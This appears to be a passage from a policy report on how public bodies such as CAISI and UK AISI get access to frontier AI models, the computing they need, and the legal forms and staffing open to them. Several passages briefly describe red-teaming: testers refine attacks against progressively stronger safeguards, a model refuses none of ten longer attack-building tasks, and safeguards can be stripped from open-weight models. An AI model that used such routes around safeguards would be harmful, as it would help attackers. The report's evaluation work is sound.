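| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 40% of tasks | GPT-5: 74% | Behind the leading American models |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32% of tasks (partly estimated) | GPT-5.5: 71% | Similar to GPT-5, released 8 months earlier |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 39% of tasks | GPT-5.5: 71% | Similar to GPT-5.2, released 6 months earlier |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Step 17 of 32 on average | Best models: step 28.5 | Not measured |

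The DeepSeek result shows why a public body should have its own tests. By the company's figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. It scored 90% on a public science test, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. But on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI had built and kept private, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI had chosen its tests before seeing the results, so it couldn't pick the ones that made V4 Pro look worse.

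CAISI also tested behaviour and safeguards. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when CAISI questioned it in Chinese and 7% in English. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved building a working attack. CAISI warned that users who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its safeguards altogether. It did not test a version with the safeguards removed, which would have been closer to what a determined criminal would use.

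The Kimi K3 test was narrower because the model's parameters were not yet public and its hosting limited which tests the two institutes could run. They estimated its overall hacking ability from a single set of 41 tasks, so the margin of error was wider than for other models. Extra GPUs would not have helped until the institutes could download the model.

### Public supercomputers and private data centres

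Private AI data centres are now much larger than any public research computer. The largest, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, can supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, about 824. Epoch AI's estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Aurora, the Argonne supercomputer on which INCITE allocates time, draws about 39 megawatts under full load, so New Carlisle's capacity is roughly 27 times Aurora's draw.

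Counting chips gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that in May 2026 the data centre with the most computing capacity, Meta's Prometheus, had the equivalent of about 760,000 Nvidia H100 chips. El Capitan, Livermore's largest supercomputer, has about 44,500 processors, each roughly as fast as an H100 for AI work, so Prometheus had about 17 times its capacity. El Capitan is also reserved mainly for nuclear weapons research. The capacity of the largest private data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while a public supercomputer usually stays the same size until it is replaced.

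For most tests, this gap doesn't matter. If the model writes 1% of the 500 billion tokens in the long version of the illustrative test, it has to generate 5 billion. One Sophia node running a 70-billion-parameter model generated 1,432 tokens a second, and four nodes generated 4,131. At those rates, one node would take 40 days and four nodes would take two weeks. A larger model would be slower, and reading the other 99% would add time, but a testing body could make up for both with a few dozen modern servers rather than hundreds of thousands of chips.

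The gap would matter to researchers who wanted to repeat a frontier model's training to find when a dangerous behaviour first appeared, or to see what tens of thousands of agents could do together. A developer can run that many agents for days, and a public laboratory probably can't. A closed model runs in the developer's data centre, so testers are limited by how many requests the developer lets them send.

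## Getting access to the models

At a supercomputer centre, researchers apply to use a machine that the public has paid for. A public body that wants to test a closed AI model applies to a company, which decides whether to allow it. The company does not have to publish its criteria, give reasons for a refusal or hear an appeal. It can give one tester a week with the finished product and another several months with early versions that no customer will see.

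### What each level of access reveals

Access can mean anything from typing questions into a finished product to examining a model's internal calculations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three groups. With black-box access, testers see only what the model writes. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, and white-box access lets testers observe and change nearly everything. The first three rows of the table are all black-box access.

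| What the developer provides | What the tester can find out |
|---|---|
| Answers, with the usual safeguards on | How the product behaves for customers, and whether tricks get round its safeguards |
| A version with the safeguards removed | What the model could do for someone who had defeated the safeguards |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether a wrong answer came from a refusal, a misunderstanding or a lack of ability |
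| The probability of each possible word, and the chance to retrain the model on the tester's own data (grey-box) | How likely rare answers are, and which abilities ordinary questions fail to bring out |
| All the internal calculations, with freedom to alter them (white-box) | Dangerous behaviour that questions and answers alone would miss |

In the example of the 200 hidden flaws, suppose the model solves 110 programs, refuses 40 and fails on 50. Its real ability could be from 110 to 150 programs, or 55% to 75%. The staff can find out by running the 40 again with a version that never refuses. The written reasoning helps to explain the 50 failures, though a model does not write down everything that affects its answer.

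Seeing the probability a model gives each token helps testers measure how likely a rare answer is. Suppose a dangerous answer is four tokens long, and the model gives each token a 10% chance. The chance of the whole answer is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Testers who can see the probabilities can calculate this from a single run, as long as they know which answer to look for. If they could see only the answers, they would have to ask about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of getting it at least once.

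Even white-box access does not require the developer to hand over the model's parameters. Testers can work through an interface while the parameters stay on the developer's servers, or work at the developer's offices. Developers still have reasons to be careful, because a skilled outsider can work out some of a model's design from its output probabilities alone, and a leaked list of ways around the safeguards would be useful to criminals. Testers who work with several companies may also carry know-how from one to another.

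Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with measures that other industries use for auditors, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and a staff member who handles the testers' requests. They argue largely by analogy, since outside testers of frontier models often get only black-box access.

One proposal is to match the depth of access to the release, with black-box access for a minor update, grey-box for a large jump in capability, and white-box for a step change. But someone has to judge the size of the jump before testing starts, when only the developer has used the model. A public body could start with a quick black-box test and ask for more access if the results were surprising.

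Testers also need documents from the developer. If they know the developer's standing instructions to the model, they can tell whether it avoids a subject because it was told to. The developer's own test reports would show whether the company had published only results from tests with safeguards on. The evaluation group METR once had to settle for a statement from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

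### How long a test takes

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, outside testers should get at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that testers often get much less. Testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

Testers with three weeks or less can usually run their existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they seldom have time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. In the example of the hidden flaws, staff with only a week might have had to report the first score of 60.

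A longer test takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. The developer may also keep changing the model, so the version tested in the first week differs from the one that goes on sale.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

In August 2024 CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements provided for access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. CAISI planned to work closely with UK AISI to give the companies feedback on making their models safer.

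*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reported that the agreements were not legally binding. They also left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Even so, the testers got deep access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the company provided:

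- versions of its models with no safeguards, with all of them, and with levels in between
- prototypes of new safeguards before customers got them
- documents on how the safeguards worked and where they were known to be weak
- the live scores that its filters gave to each attempted attack

Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected version of a model, then refine it against increasingly strong safeguards. At critical times, the testers were in daily contact with Anthropic's engineers, and the company redesigned part of its safeguards after one of their discoveries. UK AISI confirmed that Anthropic and OpenAI had shared non-public tools and safeguard details. These accounts come from organisations that wanted the partnership to look good, but redesigning a safeguard costs money, which suggests that the findings were useful.

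CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing on classified systems.

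The government had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. It could do so because neither side was tied to the original terms. NIST's announcement gave no minimum testing time, notice period for withdrawal or rule on what CAISI could publish. Designers of a new testing body can therefore learn from these agreements what kinds of access developers have been willing to give, but not how long they have promised to provide it.

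### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a separate route for models with advanced hacking abilities. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The process has five parts:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can hack.
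2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and helps to protect government networks, consults other officials and decides which models count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify.
4. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
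5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models. It also requires protection for the developer's secrets, but Ropes & Gray, a law firm, warned companies that the details still had to be negotiated.

Developers can decline to provide early access, in which case the NSA would presumably have to wait until it could use the model as a customer or partner. They have no say over whether the NSA designates their model, though the designation alone imposes no duty on them. A critic of the order said on X that the NSA can designate a model using a benchmark the developer can neither see nor contest (Breaking Defense, 2026). The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

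Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the longest access under the American order is about as long as the shortest that the European code recommends for most tests. A developer could offer three days and still take part. However, the 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, so the government may be able to continue testing before the public release.

The benchmark covers only hacking, not whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or whether it behaves well when it works unsupervised. CAISI also has a minor role, since the order only requires the lead departments to consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director. A civilian testing body could therefore have agreements with developers and still have little influence over the government's main programme.

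A White House official announced on 3 August that the voluntary AI safety tests were final but did not explain what they would measure or how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

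The next day, officials discussed the framework with more than ten AI companies. Some attendees were still considering whether they needed another meeting to settle the details, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese financial news service Yicai. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

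Officials also told the companies that the programme would not cover open-weight models, as Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported. This is a serious gap. A developer can withdraw a closed model or strengthen its safeguards after release, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it, so only a test before release can prevent the harm.

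Later in August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted access to "all the models". He did not say whether any developer had provided an unreleased model, and his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operating, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The article also notes that access could mean using a model through the company's service, running a copy on government computers or letting the model test the security of classified networks. An agency could have all three kinds of access without evaluating the model for anyone else's benefit.

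### What happens when access stops

Events in September 2026 showed how easily a developer can refuse to give UK AISI access to its models. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for a limited group of approved partners, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that the company had declined to submit the model to the institute. Reports emerged later that month that the institute would not get new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. This was Anthropic's second refusal in a month, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

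Anthropic reportedly skipped UK AISI's pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, though a year earlier it had described daily contact with government testers. UK AISI has experience and much more funding than CAISI, but neither gave it a right to access the model. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for creators' rights, said that an institute relying on companies to volunteer "has no teeth". The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that UK AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the refusal did not end all cooperation.

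An American developer could refuse CAISI just as easily on paper, but the US government can apply pressure in other ways. In mid-June 2026 the Commerce Department reportedly issued an export-control order that led Anthropic to take two of its best models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. At the end of the month OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved the users one by one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, calls this a system of soft compliance. In her view, a company cannot really refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security.

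This pressure may work, but it is a poor substitute for a right of access. Companies cannot predict what will trigger it, and officials could use it for reasons unrelated to any test. It can also interrupt the government's own work. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the export dispute, according to Defense One, although the administration later lifted the restrictions.

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and strong internal controls. The commitment is moral rather than legal, as the headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* indicates. A company that breaks it may be embarrassed, but a tester cannot use it to obtain a model.

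### What the nuclear laboratories contributed

Developers sometimes have a strong reason to give the government access to their models, because it has knowledge they lack. Much of what a tester needs to know about nuclear weapons is classified, so an AI company cannot obtain it just by hiring physicists.

Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the weapons laboratories. Government specialists tested the company's models for nuclear risks. Anthropic and the NNSA then developed a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about power stations. The company could use the government's judgement of what was dangerous without receiving the secrets behind it.

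According to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, the company now runs the classifier on real conversations, and early data suggested that it worked well. Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could set up similar safeguards with the NNSA. Outsiders would find it hard to check how well the classifier works, because a full test would need the classified answers.

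At the supercomputer centres, outside researchers brought their expertise to the government's machines. In the nuclear tests, the government instead supplied the expertise to test a company's model. Such expertise gives a public body something to bargain with, but mainly in fields such as nuclear weapons and intelligence on foreign hackers, where the law keeps the knowledge inside government. A developer can hire its own doctors to check whether its model gives bad medical advice.

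### Who designs a test and who can run it

A public body can take part in an evaluation without controlling much of it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish two kinds of authority. Design authority is control over what testers measure, how they score it and who writes up the findings. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing, data, money and model access the test needs. A tester holds infrastructure authority only if a provider cannot withdraw these resources at will.

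| | Tester controls the infrastructure | Others control the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester controls the design** | Constrained independence: the tester's resources are the main limit | Dependent innovation: the tester can plan the work but cannot be sure of running it |
| **Others control the design** | Execution without design: the tester runs other people's tests | Extractive collaboration: the tester supplies data or labour |

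Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects. Teams that controlled only the design never had more than partial independence. This follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes being able to run and repeat a test. Two teams reached a high level of independence, and both controlled their own computing. One was a group of South African universities that had no dedicated funding and used their own computers, paid cloud services and volunteers.

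They then examined three joint tests that the international network of AI safety institutes held in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The table groups the network's ten members by their documented roles. Britain and Singapore had a role in all three tests, and the other eight each had a role in two.

| Role | Members | Helped to design the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Led and ran models every time | Britain and Singapore | Every time |
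| Led and ran models once | Japan and the United States | Once each |
| Ran models but never led | Australia (twice); the EU AI Office, France and South Korea (once each) | Australia and France twice, South Korea once, the EU AI Office never |
| Never ran models | Canada and Kenya | Kenya once, Canada never |

The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools to analyse the results. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the July 2025 exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform. Canada never ran a model either, so national wealth does not explain which countries ran them. The reports may leave out some of the smaller members' work, and Kenya or Canada may have chosen its role.

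The division of work affected quality. In the July 2025 exercise, automatic graders disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of answers, depending on the grading model. The graders were generally least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya had Kiswahili speakers who could notice errors, but it had not designed the scoring.

Developers did not always limit access to the models. In November 2024 the leading institutes tested a version of Llama, and in the language tests of February 2025 Singapore tested Mistral Large and Gemma. All three models were open-weight, so any member with enough computing power could have run them without depending on the institutes that did. An American testing body that shares work with universities or foreign partners could make them dependent in the same way if it keeps all the machines and scoring tools for itself.

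CAISI controls both the design of a test and its infrastructure, by Adan and colleagues' standard, when it runs GLM-5.2 on its own servers. When it tests a closed model, it can still write the questions, but the developer can end its access. A researcher with an ACCESS award has more secure access, because the award gives her a set amount of time under published rules.

### Legal powers in Europe and a bill in Congress

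European Union law lets regulators demand access to models. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if a developer's documents are not enough to determine whether the developer is following the law. It can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate serious risks, especially after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The office can appoint outside experts and demand access through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

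This power took effect on 2 August 2026, so the office has had little time to use it. It needs one of the grounds in the Act to do so, which means it cannot routinely test every model before release. The Act covers models offered in the European Union, and a developer could keep a model out of that market. The office will also need its own test methods. In the July 2025 joint exercise, it ran hacking tests that others had designed, the only example Adan and colleagues found of running tests without designing them.

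The European code of practice covers testing that is more routine. Developers that sign it agree to give outside testers appropriate access, information and time. But the code does not define "appropriate" in practical terms, which is why Charnock and colleagues wrote their guide to the levels of access.

In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a tougher proposal in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and parameters on request. They could not release a model without complying, and violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

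| Arrangement | What the tester can get | What happens if the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Models before and after release, often with reduced safeguards | No known penalty |
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | No penalty in the order |
| EU AI Act | Access through an interface or other means, including source code | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
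| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Code, training data and parameters | No release, and at least $1 million a day |

For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion a year, the maximum European fine would be $600 million. At the minimum American rate of $1 million a day, fines would take 600 days to reach that sum. A full year of them would be less than 2% of the developer's turnover, so the ban on release would be the stronger threat.

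The Energy Department would be a sensible host in some ways. It already has large computers, classified systems and the nuclear specialists who helped Anthropic. If developers handed over their parameters, it could do white-box tests on its own machines and rerun old models for years. But it would then hold copies of several of the most valuable and dangerous models in the world, and foreign spies would try to steal them. Testing on the developer's servers avoids this risk but lets the developer watch the test.

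### The case for asking and the case for compelling

People who favour voluntary access argue that it wins deeper cooperation. A law can require a company to open an interface, but it can't as easily make engineers explain, day to day, which safeguards worry them. If the company could be fined, its lawyers may also tell staff to provide only what the statute requires. Voluntary agreements can change as quickly as the technology does, and NIST says that CAISI's agreements were written to allow this.

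The access that Anthropic and OpenAI gave in 2025 supports this argument, but nobody yet knows how much they would have given under a well-designed law. They may also have cooperated partly because they expected to be regulated if they did not. Banks and drug companies cannot refuse inspections, yet many still speak frankly to inspectors because they will need to deal with them again.

The strongest argument for compulsory testing is that it covers developers that would rather not take part. These developers may have the weakest safeguards, so a voluntary programme could miss the least careful companies. The Congressional Research Service similarly warned of gaps under the executive order if major developers declined to take part. Some developers accept the argument. Anthropic reportedly supports compulsory testing and even a government power to block dangerous models, although it turned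 down UK AISI.

A law could set a minimum and leave the rest to negotiation. The minimum might be a version with reduced safeguards, 20 working days before release, and the right to repeat part of the test afterwards. Developers could then offer documents, internal access and daily contact in return for something they want, such as the kind of classified knowledge the NNSA provided. Some companies would give only the minimum, but a tester would still have a model to test, which UK AISI did not have with Mythos 5.1.

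Until Congress passes such a law, a testing body has to negotiate what access it can through its contracts. It should ask for several years of access with written renewal terms, several months' notice before a developer withdraws, and permission to finish any test it has started. NSF gave the Pittsburgh centre two years of money when it ended the centre's funding, and testers need similar protection against losing a model. The contract should also let the body announce that a developer has declined a test, so that customers and insurers can ask the developer why.

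## Choosing a legal form and hiring testers

A testing body's legal form determines who signs its contracts with developers, who employs its testers and who can dismiss them. The federal government has used three forms for its research facilities. A university can run a centre with a federal award, as Illinois and San Diego did for NSF. A contractor can run a laboratory on the government's behalf, as at Argonne. A department can also set up its own office, as the Commerce Department did with CAISI.

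| | University centre | Contractor-run laboratory | Office inside a department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the staff | The university | The contractor | The government |
| Who sets pay | The university | The contractor, at a cost the government accepts as reasonable | The government, under a cap set by law |
| Who can give orders | University managers | The sponsoring agency sets goals, and the contractor's managers run the work | The department's political leaders |
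| How fast it can hire | At the university's usual pace | Like a private employer, once the laboratory exists | Faster than most federal offices, if it can skip the usual ranking of candidates |
| What outside work is barred | Whatever the university's rules bar, though many allow some paid consulting | Competing for most federal contracts | Work that conflicts with official duties |

### The rules for each form

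NSF paid for its centres through cooperative agreements, which are like grants except that the agency takes an active part in the project. This form does not suit every kind of testing. Under the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul*, the government's revised purchasing rules, an agency should use a grant or cooperative agreement when its main purpose is to support research for the public, and a contract when it mainly wants to buy something for the government's own benefit. A university centre that lent computers to outside testers and developed better tests could have a cooperative agreement. If the government mainly wanted to know whether a particular model was dangerous, it would be buying a service and would probably need a contract.

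NSF also had little direct control over the people at its centres. It could not make Pittsburgh merge with Illinois, for example, and could do little except withdraw funding. This limited control protects scientists from interference, but it might frustrate a government that urgently needs a test.

Nearly all of the Energy Department's national laboratories are federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs). A university, non-profit or company runs each FFRDC, mainly for one sponsoring agency. The agency can share confidential data with the FFRDC, including other companies' secrets, on terms that ordinary contractors do not get. In return, the FFRDC must be objective, have no organisational conflicts of interest and disclose all its affairs to its sponsor.

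An FFRDC may not compete with other organisations for federal contracts, except contracts to run an FFRDC. The organisation that runs it can still compete through its other divisions. The FFRDC can work for other federal agencies if private companies do not offer the same service.

The rules are less clear about work for AI developers. Each sponsoring agreement must state whether the FFRDC can accept work from outsiders, and from whom. Schwabe's *FAR Part 35* (2025) shows that the old rule's examples of possible outsiders included profit-making organisations, but the new rule's examples do not. These are only examples, so they may not rule out tests that a developer pays for. Anyone who wants to charge developers should settle this before signing the agreement.

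To set up an FFRDC, an agency has to:

1. show that existing organisations cannot meet its need effectively
2. publish a notice at least 90 days before it issues the contract, unless a law requires the FFRDC
3. make sure that the government has enough expertise of its own to judge the work
4. notify the White House science office
5. define the mission, control costs and plan for reasonably steady funding
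6. get the approval of the head of the agency

The agreement lasts up to five years. The agency can renew the agreement for up to five more after reviewing whether it still needs the FFRDC and whether the FFRDC has stayed objective and up to date. If the agency no longer needs the FFRDC, another agency can take it over. If none does, the FFRDC has to close in an orderly way. The rules encourage long relationships because continuity attracts good staff.

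These rules may change again, because the revised texts are interim until the government completes formal rulemaking, according to Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council releases multiple RFO proposed rules*. The revision kept the main FFRDC policies but put them in plainer language, according to *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 35* (Koses, 2025), a memo from the government's purchasing agency. The Commerce Department (2025) set its own switch to the new text for 15 January 2026.

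An office inside a department needs no sponsoring agreement, and its staff are civil servants. The department's leaders can change the office's mission with an announcement, as the commerce secretary did with CAISI in June 2025. The office can also hire fairly quickly if it has the right authority. NIST has advertised for CAISI testers under direct-hire authority, which agencies can use when they face a severe shortage of candidates. One such post was open to applicants for less than three weeks. Executive Gov reported that CAISI also planned to bring in guest researchers and work with non-profit organisations, so not everyone who helps it has to join the civil service.

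### Why the NSF centres could afford to lose people

Marshall's *The Great U.S. Supercomputer* reports that state universities were already luring researchers away from the NSF centres while all five were still open, offering money and powerful computers of their own. This hurt the centres more than it hurt American science, because the scientists kept working on similar problems and the universities that hired them now had both supercomputers and people who could use them.

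The best-known departures were from NCSA, the centre in Illinois. In 1993 its programmers released Mosaic, the first popular graphical web browser. By December people were downloading more than 5,000 copies a month, according to NCSA's *A Legacy of Innovation*. Marc Andreessen, one of Mosaic's main authors, left, and in 1994 he and the businessman Jim Clark founded the company that became Netscape. They hired several other members of the Mosaic team.

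Illinois had lost much of the team behind its most famous product. But NSF had paid the centre to develop useful technology and spread it, and Netscape served that aim by bringing the web to millions of people. The Apache group took over the centre's web server software, HTTPd, and developed it into a free server that remained popular for decades. The losses did not ruin the centre, and Illinois went on to win NSF's 1997 competition and lead the XSEDE programme from 2011.

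A testing body can't so easily count it as a success when its testers leave. It has to judge the next model reliably, and much of the knowledge it needs for that is in its testers' heads. In the example of the 200 hidden flaws, a new tester with the same programs might have accepted the first score. The body also can't publish its secret questions so that others can carry on the work, as Apache did with HTTPd. If a departing tester joins a developer, the body has a conflict of interest to manage as well.

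The amount of work lost to turnover depends on how long testers stay. Suppose a body has 40 testers and needs nine months to replace each one who leaves, three to hire someone and six to train them. If testers stay for two years on average, about 20 leave each year and the body loses 15 person-years of work, more than a third of its capacity. If they stay for five years, eight leave each year and it loses six person-years, or 15%.

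Some turnover is still useful. Former testers could improve the tests that developers run before anyone outside sees a model, or help a hospital decide which model to buy. New recruits bring recent knowledge of how companies train models. But the testing body has to keep enough experienced people to repeat its own tests, whereas the NSF centres did not need the Mosaic team for that purpose.

### What testers earn

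CAISI advertised an AI evaluation job in December 2025 at $120,579 to $195,200 a year, according to NIST. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) lists a similar job in February 2026 at $121,785 to $197,200. The top of each range was that year's cap on most federal salaries.

AI companies pay much more than the federal cap allows. The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, says in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* that researchers who have just finished a PhD often receive twice the cap, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. With a cap of about $195,000, that is about $390,000 for new PhDs and at least $975,000 for senior researchers.

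Contractor-run laboratories fall between the two. The civil-service cap does not apply to their staff, but federal law limits how much of an employee's pay a contractor can charge to the government. The limit was $646,000 in 2024, so a contractor could match the developers' offers to new PhDs but not those to senior researchers. But few laboratories can afford to pay that much. The Software Engineering Institute, a defence FFRDC at Carnegie Mellon University, has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million, or about $186,000 per person for pay, computers and other running costs.

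| Employer | Amount a year | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, February 2026 | $121,785 to $197,200 | Advertised salary |
| Software Engineering Institute | About $186,000 on average | The whole budget divided by the number of staff |
| Any federal contractor, 2024 | Up to $646,000 | The most it could charge the government for one employee's pay |
| AI company, new PhD | About $390,000 | Total pay |
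| AI company, senior researcher | $975,000 or more | Total pay |

The table somewhat exaggerates the pay gap, because total pay at a company can include bonuses and shares, while the federal salaries leave out pensions and other benefits. The gap is still very large, and moving testers to a contractor would not close it without a bigger budget. Thirty testers at $390,000 each would cost $11.7 million a year, more than CAISI's entire $10 million budget.

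Good people may still work for the government despite lower pay. The Federation of American Scientists points out that many leading industry researchers have looked for university jobs at drastically lower salaries because they wanted more freedom in their research. That supports the federation's case for a new laboratory, but it applies less well to testers who must keep their test questions secret. A testing body can offer other attractions, such as access to classified knowledge and the chance to examine several companies' models. It also needs biologists and security specialists, and developers may not offer all of them as much as they pay leading AI researchers.

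Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic's technical staff in December 2024, is one example. In spring 2026 he was willing to lead CAISI, presumably for much less money. CAISI lost him within days for a reason other than pay.

### CAISI's changes of leadership

CAISI already had trouble keeping people when it was the AI Safety Institute. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 after a year in the job, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). Two weeks later, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs. New federal employees are normally on probation, which makes them easier to dismiss, so a young office is especially exposed to such cuts.

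In April 2026 the administration chose Burns as director and then removed him. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that he was asked to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. But Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was still completing the hiring process when the Commerce Department picked someone else.

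His replacement, Chris Fall, had a very different background. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science and then spent about three years as a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit that runs several FFRDCs (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a new director within weeks (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

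NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of CAISI. He had led NIST only since 30 June, so he was new to both jobs. By 8 November CAISI still had no permanent director and had lost other staff, ABC News reported. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a news report cited by Reuters. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Six months earlier, two White House officials had been invited to help manage CAISI.

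The testers kept working during some of this. CAISI published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, the month Fall resigned, and of GLM-5.3 in September. A skilled team with its own computers can apparently test open-weight models for months without a permanent director.

Other work probably suffers more. A developer deciding whether to lend CAISI a model without safeguards will want to know who will be in charge next month. An acting head who also runs NIST has less time to negotiate with developers or ask Congress for money. Most people who have trained frontier models have worked for one of a few companies, so candidates for testing jobs may also worry that the administration will object to their last employer.

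A contractor could give testers some protection, because the White House cannot directly dismiss a contractor's employees. The White House can still pressure the contractor or decline to renew the agreement. A university has more distance from the government but less of the daily contact that makes an in-house office useful.

### The British institute

UK AISI is also an office inside a government department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has built a much larger team than CAISI's budget would allow. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, including former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

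In 2025 the institute advertised most technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 a year. This included a base salary and an allowance for technical skills, which let the institute pay specialists more without changing the basic salary scale. The pay was not extraordinary, since the top of the range was close to the American federal cap at that year's exchange rates. But salaries are generally lower in Britain, so the money was probably more competitive there than it would be in San Francisco.

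The institute has also produced work steadily, including its hacking tests, and has played a leading role in the international network's joint exercises. Its output alone cannot show whether its tests are better than CAISI's, because its budget is much larger.

The comparison suggests that an office inside a department can recruit and keep a capable team if the government funds it and lets it do its work. CAISI's troubles in 2026 came more from its small budget and changes of leadership than from its legal form. But the British institute also depends on ministers, so a future government could cut it just as easily.

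### A new laboratory for the Commerce Department

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Commerce Department to sponsor an FFRDC called the National AI Laboratory. It would study how to measure AI models, test them for security risks, and help the department set international standards and decide which AI technology to keep from foreign buyers. The federation offers two sizes:

- a prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff, at a few tens of millions of dollars a year
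- a full laboratory, for which it gives the $130 million Software Engineering Institute as a comparison

Even the prototype would cost more than CAISI. The federation does not expect either version to train a frontier model from scratch, which can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. It estimates that experiments on existing models would need millions of dollars of computing a year.

The main advantage is that the laboratory would be exempt from federal hiring rules and the federal pay cap. It could also give researchers long projects and let them publish. A panel of experts quoted in the proposal thought the best sponsors set the objectives and let the laboratory decide how to meet them. For AI testing, the government might ask how much a model helps an amateur hacker, and the laboratory would choose the tasks, recruit the volunteers and decide how many attempts to run.

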